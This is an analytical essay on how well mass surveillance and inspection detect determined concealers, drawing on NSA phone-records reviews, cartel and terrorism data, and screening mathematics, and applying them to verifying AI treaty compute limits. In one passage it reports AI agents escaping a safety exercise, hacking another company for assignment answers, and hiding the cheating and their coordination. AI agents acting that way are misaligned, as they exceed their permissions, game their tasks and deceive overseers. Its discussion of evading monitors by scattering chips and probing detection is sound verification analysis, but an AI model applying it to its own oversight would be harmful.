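# Does Large-Scale Surveillance Catch Determined Covert Actors? The Evidence and What It Implies for Monitoring AI

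## What it means to catch a covert actor

Large-scale surveillance means collecting or checking information about a whole population, most of it under no suspicion, to find the few people, organisations or states doing something forbidden. Intelligence agencies do this when they intercept internet traffic or store phone records. Airports screen passengers and banks screen payments, and inspectors looking for secret weapons programmes do something similar with factories, customs papers and satellite pictures. Officials and their critics have long argued about how often large-scale surveillance finds someone who is trying hard to stay hidden. The argument now matters for AI policy too, because several proposals for limiting AI development assume that somebody would notice cheating.

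One such proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues expect little trust between the parties, so a key aim of the treaty is to assure each government that the others are not running secret projects.

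National bills raise the same problem. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 2026 announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes a US bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules. The bill, which has not become law, would also direct the government to seek international agreements against building superintelligence anywhere. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, extends the ban to systems that somebody could easily modify to match human performance across a broad range of tasks. To enforce that clause, an inspector would have to find systems that have not yet shown this ability, and whose owners may never have tested for it. Law-abiding companies will comply with such rules even if nobody checks, but whether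 others do depends largely on how likely an inspector is to find them, and how soon.

### Bulk and targeted collection

Bulk collection means gathering data on a large population, most of whom are not suspects, for later searching. Targeted collection means gathering data on named people, accounts or sites chosen beforehand. Much of the appeal of bulk collection is that it lets analysts search past records. An analyst who learns a suspect's phone number today can look up last year's calls only if somebody stored them at the time.

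The line between bulk and targeted collection is blurry. *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015), a National Research Council study written for US intelligence officials after Edward Snowden leaked documents about their programmes, criticised a presidential directive that in effect called any filtered collection targeted. Under that rule, collection with a filter as broad as "Syria" was targeted, while unfiltered recording of a signal that carried one person's traffic was bulk. The study preferred to call collection bulk if a significant portion of the data concerned people who were not current targets, though it conceded that "significant" is imprecise.

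Britain's parliament had a similar argument in 2016, over a bill that gave the intelligence agencies several bulk powers. Anderson (2016), then the country's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, assessed the practical case for those powers in *Report of the Bulk Powers Review*. He points out that the bill used "bulk" only for data the government itself acquires, so the term excluded records that phone companies must keep by law. He also objects to calling bulk collection "mass surveillance", because the law limits who may look at the stored data. But he acknowledges that, under European human rights law, collecting and filtering messages interferes with privacy even if no one reads them.

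### The determined concealer

Suppose a landlord forbids subletting and searches rental websites every week for his own flats. One tenant posts photographs of her living room under her real name, and he finds her within days. Another tenant knows about the search, so he lets his spare room by word of mouth and takes cash, and the search will never find him. If the landlord judges the search by the tenants it catches, he will think it works well.

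The neighbour is a small-scale example of a determined concealer, an actor who expects surveillance and spends money, skill and time on staying hidden. Spies, smugglers, terrorist cells and governments with secret weapons programmes also fit this description, though their budgets differ enormously. Software may now fit it too. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents broke out of a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face in search of answers to their assignment, and tried to hide both the cheating and their coordination.

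### Four things that "it worked" can mean

A database of phone records can contribute to a terrorism case in several ways. It can lead police to a person they had never heard of. It can add detail about someone they were already watching, such as a second phone or a new contact. It can help officers step in before an attack, or help investigators reconstruct who had spoken to whom after one. An agency can truthfully describe any of these as a contribution to a counter-terrorism investigation, but a reader who sees only that phrase will probably assume that the records revealed an unknown suspect or helped prevent an attack.

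Anderson ran into this problem at the start of his review. The government's published case for the powers sorted their uses into overlapping categories, so he asked the three British agencies (MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, which intercepts communications) to agree on a single scheme. They agreed on three stages of work, with no separate stage for explaining an event afterwards. "Identify" runs from an initial scrap of information to the point where a threat is clear, "understand" adds detail about the threat, and "action" covers arrests, reports and the recruitment of agents.

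The "identify" stage is narrower than it sounds. The agencies define target discovery as identifying people of interest from lead intelligence, such as an informant's tip-off, a tweet or data from a seized device. Leads like these usually exist because someone has already made a mistake or been informed on. The agencies can also search the data for odd patterns without a lead, but they describe this mainly as a way to spot malicious software. A determined concealer leaves few leads, so a good record of discovery from leads is weak evidence of how well the agencies can find people without them.

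Counting only foiled plots would still be a mistake. Much intelligence work is useful early, before there is a crime to prevent, and ruling out a suspect has value that doesn't show up in arrest figures. Anderson rightly makes this point against people who want a simple tally, but it also makes the agencies' claims harder to check.

### Rates, times and alternatives

Suppose the landlord, who owns 200 flats, has 20 tenants who secretly sublet. He accuses ten people and is right about eight.

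- The detection rate is the share of real targets that a method finds. Here it is eight out of 20, or 40%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of innocent people, payments or sites that a method wrongly flags: two of the 180 honest tenants, about 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real targets, here eight out of ten.

Precision also depends on the base rate, which is how common real targets are in the population. If far fewer tenants sublet, the same search would have lower precision. The landlord cannot calculate his detection rate, because he does not know that 20 tenants are subletting.

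*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification as whatever gives one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. An inspection that finds nothing should raise that confidence only to the extent that it was likely to catch a violation if there had been one.

Detection time is the time from the start of a hidden activity to its discovery. It matters more when the activity cannot be undone. A tax inspector who uncovers a fraud three years late can still bill for the unpaid tax, but if a government learns of a finished AI model three months late, the owner may already have copied it many times.

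A programme's counterfactual contribution, meaning what it found that other available means would not have, is the hardest quantity to establish. Anderson thought a success could rarely be credited to one power alone, since investigators combine many sources. He therefore asked whether a power had made a significant contribution, which is an easier test to pass, and separately whether less intrusive methods could have achieved the same result. He would not ask whether the money could have done more good elsewhere, for instance on extra armed police, because he had no evidence on the costs and thought the choice was political. The National Research Council committee considered only technical substitutes for bulk collection and reported that it could not find broadly useful metrics for deciding when an alternative would do. So even reviewers with security clearances have mostly answered a narrower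 question than the public tends to ask.

### Who checks, and what they can see

In the United States the main specialist reviewer has been the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. David Medine, then its chairman, told Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (2014) that it was an independent agency within the executive branch, tasked with ensuring that counter-terrorism work takes account of privacy and civil liberties. Its members could study classified material and publish their conclusions, and their two 2014 reports on American surveillance programmes still shape the debate. The board is now much weaker, which Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) attributes to the removal of all but one of its members in 2025. The board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), a staff report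 on a law that lets the government collect foreigners' messages from American companies, lists only one member, Beth Williams. Civil liberties groups questioned the report's largely favourable verdict. In November 2026 the firing of two other members was still before the courts, and James (2026) argued in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* that the judges should protect the board's independence.

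Britain divides oversight of its intelligence agencies among several bodies. A parliamentary committee takes evidence from the agencies in closed session, and a tribunal hears complaints and can examine secret evidence. At the time of Anderson's review, two commissioners also inspected the agencies and put sensitive findings in classified annexes. They mostly checked whether staff obeyed the rules. The commissioner for interception counted 57 errors in 2013 and 60 in 2014. Error counts give some indication of how careful staff were, but they don't measure effectiveness, because an agency could make no errors and still catch nobody.

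Audit offices, such as the US Government Accountability Office, examine cost and management, and sometimes send undercover testers. Public inquiries can often compel witnesses and read secret files, but they usually follow a disaster, so they study one failure in depth without examining the cases that went well. Academics usually have the least access. The EU-funded SURVEILLE project produced about 40 papers scoring surveillance technologies for usefulness, ethics and legal risk, but called its own estimates of effectiveness "educated guesswork", so Anderson gave them little weight.

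Anderson's own access was exceptional. His team questioned about 85 intelligence officials, examined about 60 case studies and read the intelligence reports behind many of them. But the conditions of that access reduced the review's independence. Security vetting takes four to six months, and Liberty (2016), a civil liberties group that campaigned for the review, noted that he submitted his report two months after the government published its terms, so he could recruit only people who already had clearance. The team's technical expert was a former GCHQ director of technology. Anderson reasonably defended this choice on the grounds that hardly anybody else knew the systems well enough to challenge GCHQ about them. The team also included a barrister with long experience of contesting secret evidence on behalf of suspects.

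The government's published case for the bulk powers had relied on 19 examples, some of them hypothetical. Anderson did not think a handful of successes was enough, however well documented. Agencies choose which cases to present, leave out the targets they missed, and seldom explain what would have happened without the programme. So he also asked for failures and for internal papers in which staff had discussed the value of the powers, including papers unhelpful to the agencies. They told him that nobody had made such a request before, then gave him a large quantity of papers without redactions. This is close to the best that a review of case files can do, but it could not produce a detection rate, and Anderson accepts that he saw only a small sample of the agencies' work.

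An independent test can measure a detection rate because the testers know how many weapons there were to find. If they try to carry 50 dummy weapons through a checkpoint and the guards find 20, the detection rate is 40%. But testers are rarely as patient or as well funded as a hostile state, and guards who have heard about the exercise will search harder, so a test score is better read as an upper limit on performance against a determined covert actor.

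### Watching the computers

Compute monitoring means tracking AI chips, the sites that house them and the work done on them. An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once, and these operations make up most of the arithmetic inside an AI model. Analysts often measure capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025.

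A data centre is a building that houses racks of computers and the power supply and cooling they need. AI data centres use electricity on an industrial scale, and lawmakers have started to define them by their power use. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards. According to Legisletter's summary, *S. 4214*, the bill would cover sites above 20 megawatts that either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or use liquid cooling.

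A training run is the process that produces a model. Chips process enormous amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Developers measure the size of a run by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Using the finished model is called inference, and it can continue for years on the same chips.

The draft treaty sets its limits in these units. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than several recent models needed, and would require approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP. They would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Rough arithmetic shows why the chip limit is so low. An H100 manages around 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. Sixteen of them, running at half that speed, would take about four years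 to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand would take a little over three weeks, and at the 2025 price they would cost about $31 million. Real training runs would not match these figures exactly, but monitoring that took two months to detect a hidden site of that size would be too late to stop the run.

Compute monitoring has three jobs. The first is to follow chips by recording where each one goes from the factory onwards, through resales and across borders. This sometimes includes an end-use check, an inspection to confirm that exported goods are with the declared buyer and used as declared. Following chips is easier because only a few companies make the most advanced ones. The second job is to find undeclared facilities, which owners have kept secret even though a law or agreement requires them to report them. The treaty would use power consumption, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and surprise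 inspections, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds infrared satellite images and checks on building designs, in case a declared data centre has a hidden room. The third job is to check what known chips do, for example by confirming that a declared site is running inference and has not started a forbidden training run. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips until engineers develop tamper-resistant on-chip monitoring devices.

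Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at another. Even perfect monitoring of declared chips would not directly reveal an undeclared warehouse, although good records of chip sales might show that some chips were missing. Developers have also become better at spreading training over many small clusters, which makes searching for large buildings less effective. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats whistleblower programmes and chip custody records as more durable tools against such dispersed training, but its methods for monitoring AI chips would also fail if violators could train on thousands of ordinary consumer devices.

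A covert actor can also cheat without a hidden building. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that better data and algorithms would keep AI advancing even if governments controlled every chip. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some research as well as hardware, and enforce the restrictions partly through interviews and whistleblowers. A few researchers working out a more efficient training method need not buy many chips or draw much power, so inspectors looking for them would depend largely on someone in the group deciding to talk.

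## Why rare targets are hard to find and misses hard to count

The landlord's search was precise partly because a tenth of his tenants were subletting. Security agencies usually look for much rarer targets. Suppose a government screens 10 million people, of whom 100 are real targets, using a test with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. The test flags 90 of the targets and misses ten. It also flags 1% of the other 9,999,900 people, or about 100,000. Precision is about 0.09%, so the government would have to investigate more than 1,100 people for every target it found.

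The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which here gives the probability that a flagged case is real. With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate:

precision = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

When targets are very rare, false flags far outnumber correct ones, and a better detection rate hardly improves precision. Even a test that caught all 100 targets would have a precision of only 0.1%. To make half of the flags correct, the government would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to about nine in a million.

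Real base rates can be even lower. Sageman (2021), in *The Implication of Terrorism's Extremely Low Base Rate*, estimates that the West has about three new global jihadist terrorists per 100 million people a year. The same test on 100 million people would flag two or three of these terrorists, along with a million other people.

### Searching people and searching buildings

If an inspector applies the same test to 1,000 large sites, five of which are undeclared data centres, the test flags on average 4.5 of the five and about ten innocent sites, a precision of about 31%. An inspectorate could visit every flagged site within weeks, and could eventually visit all 1,000 if it distrusted the test. But nobody can properly investigate 100,000 people, and trying would mean reading the private records of people who are nearly all innocent.

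The comparison assumes that the false-positive rate is the same for buildings as for people. It may well be lower for buildings, because a large data centre's power supply and cooling make it stand out. *Extreme Rare Events Identification Through Jaynes Inferential Approach* argues that a needle in a haystack must be both rare and similar to the hay, like a bamboo knitting needle in a stack of bamboo shoots.

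The comparison also assumes that the five sites are on the list. If their owners split them into 50 small ones hidden among 100,000 ordinary commercial buildings, the test would flag 45 real sites and about 1,000 innocent ones, and precision would fall to about 4%. So searching sites has an advantage only if something, such as the need for a large power supply, keeps the list short.

Both calculations also assume a 90% detection rate however rare the targets are, but professional searchers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the first experiment on the question found that searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern across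 many tasks and cites evidence that airport screeners and radiologists are as prone to it as novices. Searchers can still tell targets from clutter about as well when targets are rare, but they require more evidence before calling anything a target.

### Why fraud detection did not carry over to terrorism

Banks catch credit card fraud by having computers look for unusual patterns in payments. The attacks of September 11, 2001 raised the question of whether the same technique could find terrorists. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) answered mostly no, concluding that automated terrorist identification was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal" of technology development.

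Its reasoning goes beyond the base rate. A bank's software can learn from a large stock of confirmed frauds, and the bank can settle a doubtful case by phoning the customer and tolerate a few misses. The committee knew of no data set that covered both terrorists and ordinary people and labelled them correctly. Without one, a program can only look for odd behaviour, which is common among ordinary people. Adding data can make this worse, because the more of a person's travel, purchases, calls and bank transfers a program combines, the likelier the combination is to look unusual.

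The National Research Council committee was much more positive about searches that start from a known suspect and trace contacts, money and travel. It also saw some use in searching for patterns from past plots, as long as a person checked each result and nobody faced arrest or a search because of the computer's output alone. It gave airport baggage screening as its example of a problem that suits machine learning, because an inspector can open a bag and check the result.

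This advice is now 18 years old. Current AI models can read the free text, audio and video that the committee listed among its difficulties, so analysts can probably learn more from the same records. But better software doesn't increase the number of confirmed terrorists to learn from, and the committee thought that the predictive power of the data usually mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. Searches for data centres have an advantage because there are many known ones to learn from, although few of those were built by someone trying to hide them.

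### How detection builds up over time

A weak search can still succeed if it has enough time. If inspectors have a constant 25% chance of finding a hidden project each year, they have about a 76% chance of finding it within five years (1 − 0.75⁵). That might be good enough against a weapons programme that needs a decade. But a thousand H100s could reach the draft treaty's training limit in a little over three weeks, and at the same yearly rate inspectors would have only about a 2% chance of finding them in that time.

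Economists have tried to estimate the yearly chance that the authorities will catch a cartel, a group of firms that secretly agree to fix prices. They infer it from how long each cartel had run before it was caught, since short runs imply quick detection. *Cartels* (Combe, Monnier and Legal, 2008) estimated the chance at about 13% a year in the European Union, and an earlier study of the United States put it at 13% to 17% at most. At 13% a year, about half of all cartels would still be undiscovered after five years. The true figure is probably lower, because the method uses only cartels that were eventually caught. *Probability of cartel detection* (2026), which applies the method to Peru, warns that fines will deter less if officials overestimate the chance of detection when setting them.

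Terrorist plots are shorter. Kaplan (2012), in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, used court records to date the start and end of 30 plots that finished between September 2001 and June 2011. The average plot lasted an estimated 270 days, and 95% lasted between 33 and 750 days. About three such plots ended each year. Multiplying that rate by the average duration, and correcting for five plots whose start could not be dated, gives between two and three plots in progress at any moment.

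Of the 35 plots that Kaplan identified, 28 ended in arrests and seven in an attack or an attempted one. Kaplan's data exclude plots that fizzled out, so 80% is not a reliable detection rate. Most of the plotters were disaffected individuals acting without direction from al-Qaeda, and some had an informer among them. For example, a cooperating witness went along when one man scouted the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey. The 80% is therefore weak evidence about how often a disciplined organisation would be caught.

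### Several sensors and one opponent

Inspectors can also combine methods. Suppose three sensors each have a 50% chance of detecting a hidden site, and that they are independent, so a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the others miss. The chance that all three miss the site is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so the chance that at least one detects it is 87.5%.

A concealer who knows about all three sensors will plan around all of them, so a site that escapes one is more likely to escape the others. Suppose half of the hidden sites have careless owners, and each sensor finds 90% of those sites. The other half have careful owners, and each sensor finds only 10% of theirs. An inspector would measure a 50% detection rate for each sensor, but the three together would find 99.9% of the careless owners' sites and 27% of the careful owners' sites, or about 64% overall. That average also overstates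 how well the system detects the careful owners, who are the ones inspectors most need to worry about.

The same thing happens over time. If half of all hidden projects run a 45% risk of discovery each year and the other half run a 5% risk, the average risk in the first year is 25%. But inspectors find only about 59% of the projects within five years, compared with 76% if every project ran a 25% risk each year, because the projects that survive the early years are mostly the careful ones.

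So it is better to pick sensors that fail for different reasons. Against an owner who scatters chips over small clusters, a second satellite would add little to the first, but a whistleblower might add a lot. The National Research Council committee similarly argued that the value of a data mining technique depends on how much it adds to the ones already in use, so a novel method can be worth more than a close copy of an excellent one.

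### Profiles that their targets can probe

Covert actors can sometimes test a surveillance system before they need to evade it. In 2002, US aviation authorities used a computer system with a secret profile to select passengers for extra checks. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) argued that this was less secure than selecting passengers at random. Passengers know whether they have had the extra checks, so a group can take innocent trips to learn which of its members don't fit the profile.

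Their example is an airport that can search 8% of passengers thoroughly. If staff choose at random, every attacker has an 8% chance of being searched. If the airport instead uses 6 of those 8 percentage points to search people who fit a profile and 2 to search people at random, an attacker who knows he doesn't fit the profile has only a 2% chance of being searched. Keeping the profile secret doesn't prevent this.

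Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, replied that the argument overlooks how a trial run can lead an attacker to give up. In their example, a lone attacker has a 60% chance of fitting the profile and will attack only if his chance of success is at least 25%. The extra checks stop 85% of attacks and the ordinary ones 20%. Without a trial run, his chance of success is 0.6 × 15% plus 0.4 × 80%, or 41%, so he attacks. If a trial run shows him that he fits the profile, his chance of success is only 15%, so he gives up. He attacks only in the other 40% of cases, and his overall chance of success falls to 32%.

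This works for one person, but the original argument was about groups. By the same arithmetic, if the ratings of two people were independent, there would be a 64% chance that the profile ignores at least one of them, and the pair would have a 51% chance of success. Martonosi and Barnett question whether the ratings would be independent, since intelligence services may know that the members are connected and flag them all. The danger of probing therefore depends on how many unconnected people an organisation can send, and a foreign state can presumably send more than most terrorist cells.

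Their model can also help decide where to spend money. The chance of stopping an attacker is roughly the detection rate of the ordinary checks, plus the chance that the profile flags the attacker times the extra detection from the thorough search. In their example that is 20% + 60% × 65%, or 59%. Raising the profile's chance of flagging an attacker by ten points would add 6.5 points, while raising the detection rates of both the ordinary checks and the thorough search by ten points would add ten.

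### Deterrence without arrests

In the lone attacker's case, the screening prevented an attack but caught nobody. Surveillance can also help by making people work in slower and riskier ways. The National Research Council committee judged that terrorists who have to abandon a proven method for an untried one are at a significant disadvantage. An AI developer who has to scatter chips over many small sites would probably spend more time and money. The benefit is smaller if people move to a weaker target. Martonosi and Barnett accept that an attacker deterred by airport security may attack somewhere else.

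Arrest counts are almost useless for measuring deterrence. *Quantifying the deterrent effect of anti-cartel enforcement* (Davies, Mariuzzo and Ormosi) illustrates this with an authority that catches 10% of all the cartels that would exist if there were no law against them. The authority could be a poor one that deters nobody and catches one cartel in ten, or an excellent one that deters 90% of cartels and catches all the rest.

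To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to know what people would do without enforcement. Davies and colleagues estimated this for cartels by comparing the overcharges of illegal cartels with those of legal ones, which either operated in countries without a ban or had an exemption. They then ran simulations across a range of assumptions about deterrence and detection. Their best estimate was that enforcement deters two-thirds of the potential harm, and at least half on cautious assumptions. Surveys are easier but much less reliable. One British survey of lawyers and companies implied that the law deterred at least five cartels for each one the authorities detected, while a larger follow-up put the number at 28.

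Unlike terrorism, most of the AI activity that the draft treaty would prohibit is still legal, so it can be measured before a ban. To learn later whether monitoring had deterred anyone, a government could count large sites and chip purchases before the rules took effect. It could also time the same training run on one large cluster and on several scattered ones to measure how much hiding slows training.

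### Estimating what nobody found

Investigators can estimate false positives by following up a sample of flags and seeing how many were wrong, though this is expensive. Misses are harder to count because no one knows which unflagged cases they are. The National Research Council committee suggested also reviewing a sample of unflagged cases, but acknowledged that the chance of finding a miss this way was remote. In the screening example at the start of this section, ten missed targets are spread among 9.9 million unflagged people. Analysts who reviewed 10,000 of those people at random would have about a 1% chance of finding any of the ten. If they were monitoring 1,000 sites instead, they could check every one.

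Covert tests, like the one with dummy weapons at a checkpoint, avoid the problem. In 2003, screeners at 15 US airports repeatedly failed to find weapons and explosives carried by undercover testers. The equivalent for databases is to insert invented records of terrorists, or real records of past ones, and see whether the software picks them out. These records contain only tricks that experts have thought of or that someone has already used. Frequent tests can also distort the results, because staff stop thinking of targets as rare and miss fewer of them. This helps train screeners but doesn't show how well they do on a normal day.

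Later disclosures offer another way to estimate how many cases were missed. When the auditing firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, its former clients came under extra scrutiny, which exposed old frauds. Dyck, Morse and Zingales used this in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* to estimate that only a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, and that about 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in a given year. They present the undetected share as a lower bound because extra scrutiny also misses some frauds. Later disclosures also undercount spies and secret weapons programmes, because they depend on a defector, a captured archive or a change of government, and the best-kept secrets may never be exposed this way.

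The overlap between lists of targets from two separate sources gives an estimate of how many targets are on neither list. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They trap some, mark and release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked. Suppose customs records and satellite images each lead inspectors to 40 hidden sites, with 25 on both lists. The satellite images revealed 25 of the 40 sites on the customs list, or 62.5%. If they revealed the same share of all sites, there are 64 in total. The two lists together contain 55, so nine are still hidden.

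The estimate could be badly wrong. Suppose there are 100 sites, and each source finds 70% of the careless half and 10% of the careful half. That would produce the same lists, but the inspectors would have missed 45 sites, not nine. Easy targets turn up on both lists, which makes coverage look better than it is. The estimate can also be too high if two agencies divide up the work and so rarely find the same site.

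Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, applied a more elaborate version to companies that the European Commission caught in cartels between 1985 and 2005, some of them more than once, and estimated that authorities discover less than a fifth of cartels. Ormosi treats this as an upper bound because the calculation rests on firms with at least one conviction, and firms that have never been caught are probably better at hiding. The estimate roughly agrees with those based on how long cartels last, but this is only limited reassurance because both methods use data only from detected cartels.

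When there are no lists to compare, the remaining option is simulation. *Terror Queues* models plots as customers in a waiting line and undercover agents as the staff who serve them. A new plot stays undetected until an agent finds it or it becomes an attack, as OUPblog explains, and the model can estimate the number of undetected plots from how busy the agents are. If agents spend months on people who were never going to do anything, the model will count plots that don't exist, and it will leave out plotters whom no agent could have met. The simplest model divides the known cases by an assumed detection rate, so an estimate of chip smuggling made this way doubles if the assumed rate is halved.

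## Bulk collection of phone records and messages

The National Security Agency's (NSA) collection of phone records has been examined more openly than any other bulk programme. From 2001 to 2015 the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, stored phone records covering most Americans and searched them for the contacts of suspected terrorists. Edward Snowden's leaks exposed the programme in June 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) describes how the programme worked and reviews the cases that the intelligence agencies counted as successes.

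### How a search worked

From 2006 the programme ran under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. About every 90 days a special court renewed an order that made certain phone companies send the NSA their new call records each day. Each record contained the two phone numbers and the call's date, time and length, but not what anyone said or who owned the phones. The NSA deleted records after five years unless they had turned up in a search.

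Every search began with a "seed", usually a phone number that the agencies already linked to terrorism. One of 22 officials first had to agree that specific facts gave reasonable grounds to suspect a link with a listed terrorist group. For example, one intelligence report might show a man emailing a known suspect to help with an attack, and another might give the man's phone number. The software then listed every number that had been in contact with the seed (the first hop), every number in contact with a first-hop number (the second hop) and every number in contact with a second-hop number (the third hop).

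The lists grew quickly with each hop. If each number has 75 new contacts, the first hop contains 75 numbers, the second 5,625 and the third about 420,000. Even if ten of the third-hop numbers belonged to accomplices, that would be only one in 42,000. A search was therefore useful only when analysts had some other reason to pick out particular numbers. The NSA used about 300 seeds in 2012, and the board estimated that three hops from all of them would cover more than 120 million numbers. The true figure was probably lower, because the estimate doesn't account for contacts that seeds shared.

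The NSA said it did not search the records for suspicious patterns. So a plotter could appear in the results only if a chain of at most three contacts linked him to somebody the agencies already suspected. Many innocent people had such a link, but a cell that avoided one would not appear. Records of AI chip sales would have a similar weakness. An inspector who knows of one front company could use them to trace its suppliers and customers, but might learn nothing about a buyer with no link to it.

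### The 12 success stories

After the leaks, the intelligence agencies listed 54 counter-terrorism events in which the phone records or a second programme, which collected foreigners' messages under Section 702, had "contributed to a success story". Twelve involved the phone records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board studied the classified material on all 12 and asked what the records had achieved in each case and whether a narrower request to a phone company would have done the same.

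In five cases the records suggested that a foreign suspect or plot had no contacts in the United States. In the other seven they added or confirmed details about people or plots that investigators already knew about, and the FBI had nearly always obtained the same information independently. In four cases the NSA passed on numbers quickly during an urgent investigation, but this did not help stop an attack. The board found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation into a threat to the United States. It also found that the programme had not directly contributed to discovering an unknown plot or disrupting an attack, and that in seven years it had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect.

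The most famous of the 12 was a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The NSA was monitoring an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan and intercepted emails urgently asking him how to mix explosives. The FBI traced the sender, Najibullah Zazi, to a home near Denver and followed him to New York. He gave up the plan there after an acquaintance told him that the police had been asking about him. The only concrete result from phone records in the investigation was a number for one of Zazi's accomplices, whom the FBI already knew about. Zazi was hardly a determined covert actor when he sent those emails, because he wrote urgently to an address that a careful plotter would have assumed the NSA was watching.

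Khalid Ouazzani of Kansas City came to the NSA's attention in much the same way, through a link to an extremist in Yemen whose internet traffic it was monitoring. The FBI then discovered that he was in contact with people who had begun to plan an attack on the New York Stock Exchange. David Coleman Headley, who helped organise the 2008 attack in Mumbai, was probably harder to catch, because he had been an informant for US drug investigators and presumably knew something about how they worked. The authorities arrested him only in October 2009, almost a year after the attack. They had identified him without the phone records, which then produced only numbers that the FBI also obtained by other means.

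Basaaly Moalin was the one suspect whom the programme arguably identified. In 2007 the NSA was tracking a Somali phone number linked to the militant group al-Shabaab and found an indirect connection to a number in San Diego. The FBI identified the user as Moalin, whom it had investigated several years earlier until it closed the case for lack of evidence. It reopened the case, and in 2013 a court convicted Moalin and three others of sending money to al-Shabaab. The board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway, since his number already had links to other open investigations. It also doubted that the NSA needed everyone's records to follow one foreign number. In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that the programme had been unlawful but upheld the convictions. The judges added that if officials had led the public to believe the phone records mattered to the case, that impression did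 not match the classified record.

The five negative findings may have saved investigators some time, but they are weaker evidence than they look. An absence of recorded calls to the United States shows only that nobody made such calls on the phones the NSA knew about, which would also be true if a careful plotter had contacted American accomplices by other means.

The agencies chose which of these cases to list. For *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* (2014), the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank, examined what had started the investigations of 225 people whom the United States had charged with terrorism since September 11, 2001 and who had links to al-Qaeda or shared its ideology. Phone records collected under Section 215 appeared to have started at most 1.8% of the investigations, or about four, and Section 702 surveillance 4.4%, or about ten. Informants,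 tips from the community and ordinary targeted work accounted for far more. Public records can hide the role of secret intelligence, so these percentages may be too low. The sample also consists almost entirely of people the authorities caught.

### The argument for keeping it

Two of the five board members disagreed with the recommendation to end the programme. Rachel Brand thought that a preventive tool should not have to show that it had already stopped an attack. She thought the programme's main benefit was making data immediately available if another large plot appeared, when analysts might need to search several companies' records within hours. Elisebeth Collins Cook thought that her colleagues gave too much weight to foiled plots and too little to helping investigators set priorities and check other intelligence. Both thought the programme intruded less on privacy than the majority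 believed, partly because staff had looked at less than 0.0001% of people's information.

Brand is right that seven years without a clear success does not prove the programme worthless. As the previous section explained, Kaplan counted about three jihadist plots a year ending in the United States, so roughly 20 would have ended in seven years. If the programme had a 20% chance of being the first to discover each plot, its chance of being first to discover none of them would have been about 1%. With a 10% chance per plot, that figure rises to about 12%. The record therefore makes a high detection rate very unlikely but does not rule out a low one.

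The two sides then disagree about whether other methods would have worked in a crisis. Brand's main example was Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers of September 11, 2001, who called an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego in early 2000. The NSA listened to the calls but did not have the number they came from. Brand and several officials argued that the phone records would have revealed that he was in the country. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board replied that the NSA knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked phone companies for any calls to or from it. The agencies had also failed to share what they already knew about him. The Board's argument seems stronger to me, since the search would have started from one known number and would not have needed the whole country's records.

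The majority also noted that the programme gave no warning of the subway plot, the attempt to bomb an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 or the failed Times Square car bombing. A panel that President Obama appointed also found that the phone records had not been essential to preventing attacks, and that investigators could have got the same information in time through ordinary court orders.

### What the replacement cost

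In 2015 Congress replaced the programme with a narrower one. Phone companies kept their own records, and the NSA could obtain them only under a court order, in limited quantities and up to two hops from an approved target. Landau and Lubin (2020), in *Examining the Anomalies, Explaining the Value*, trace the change to the public controversy after Snowden's leaks.

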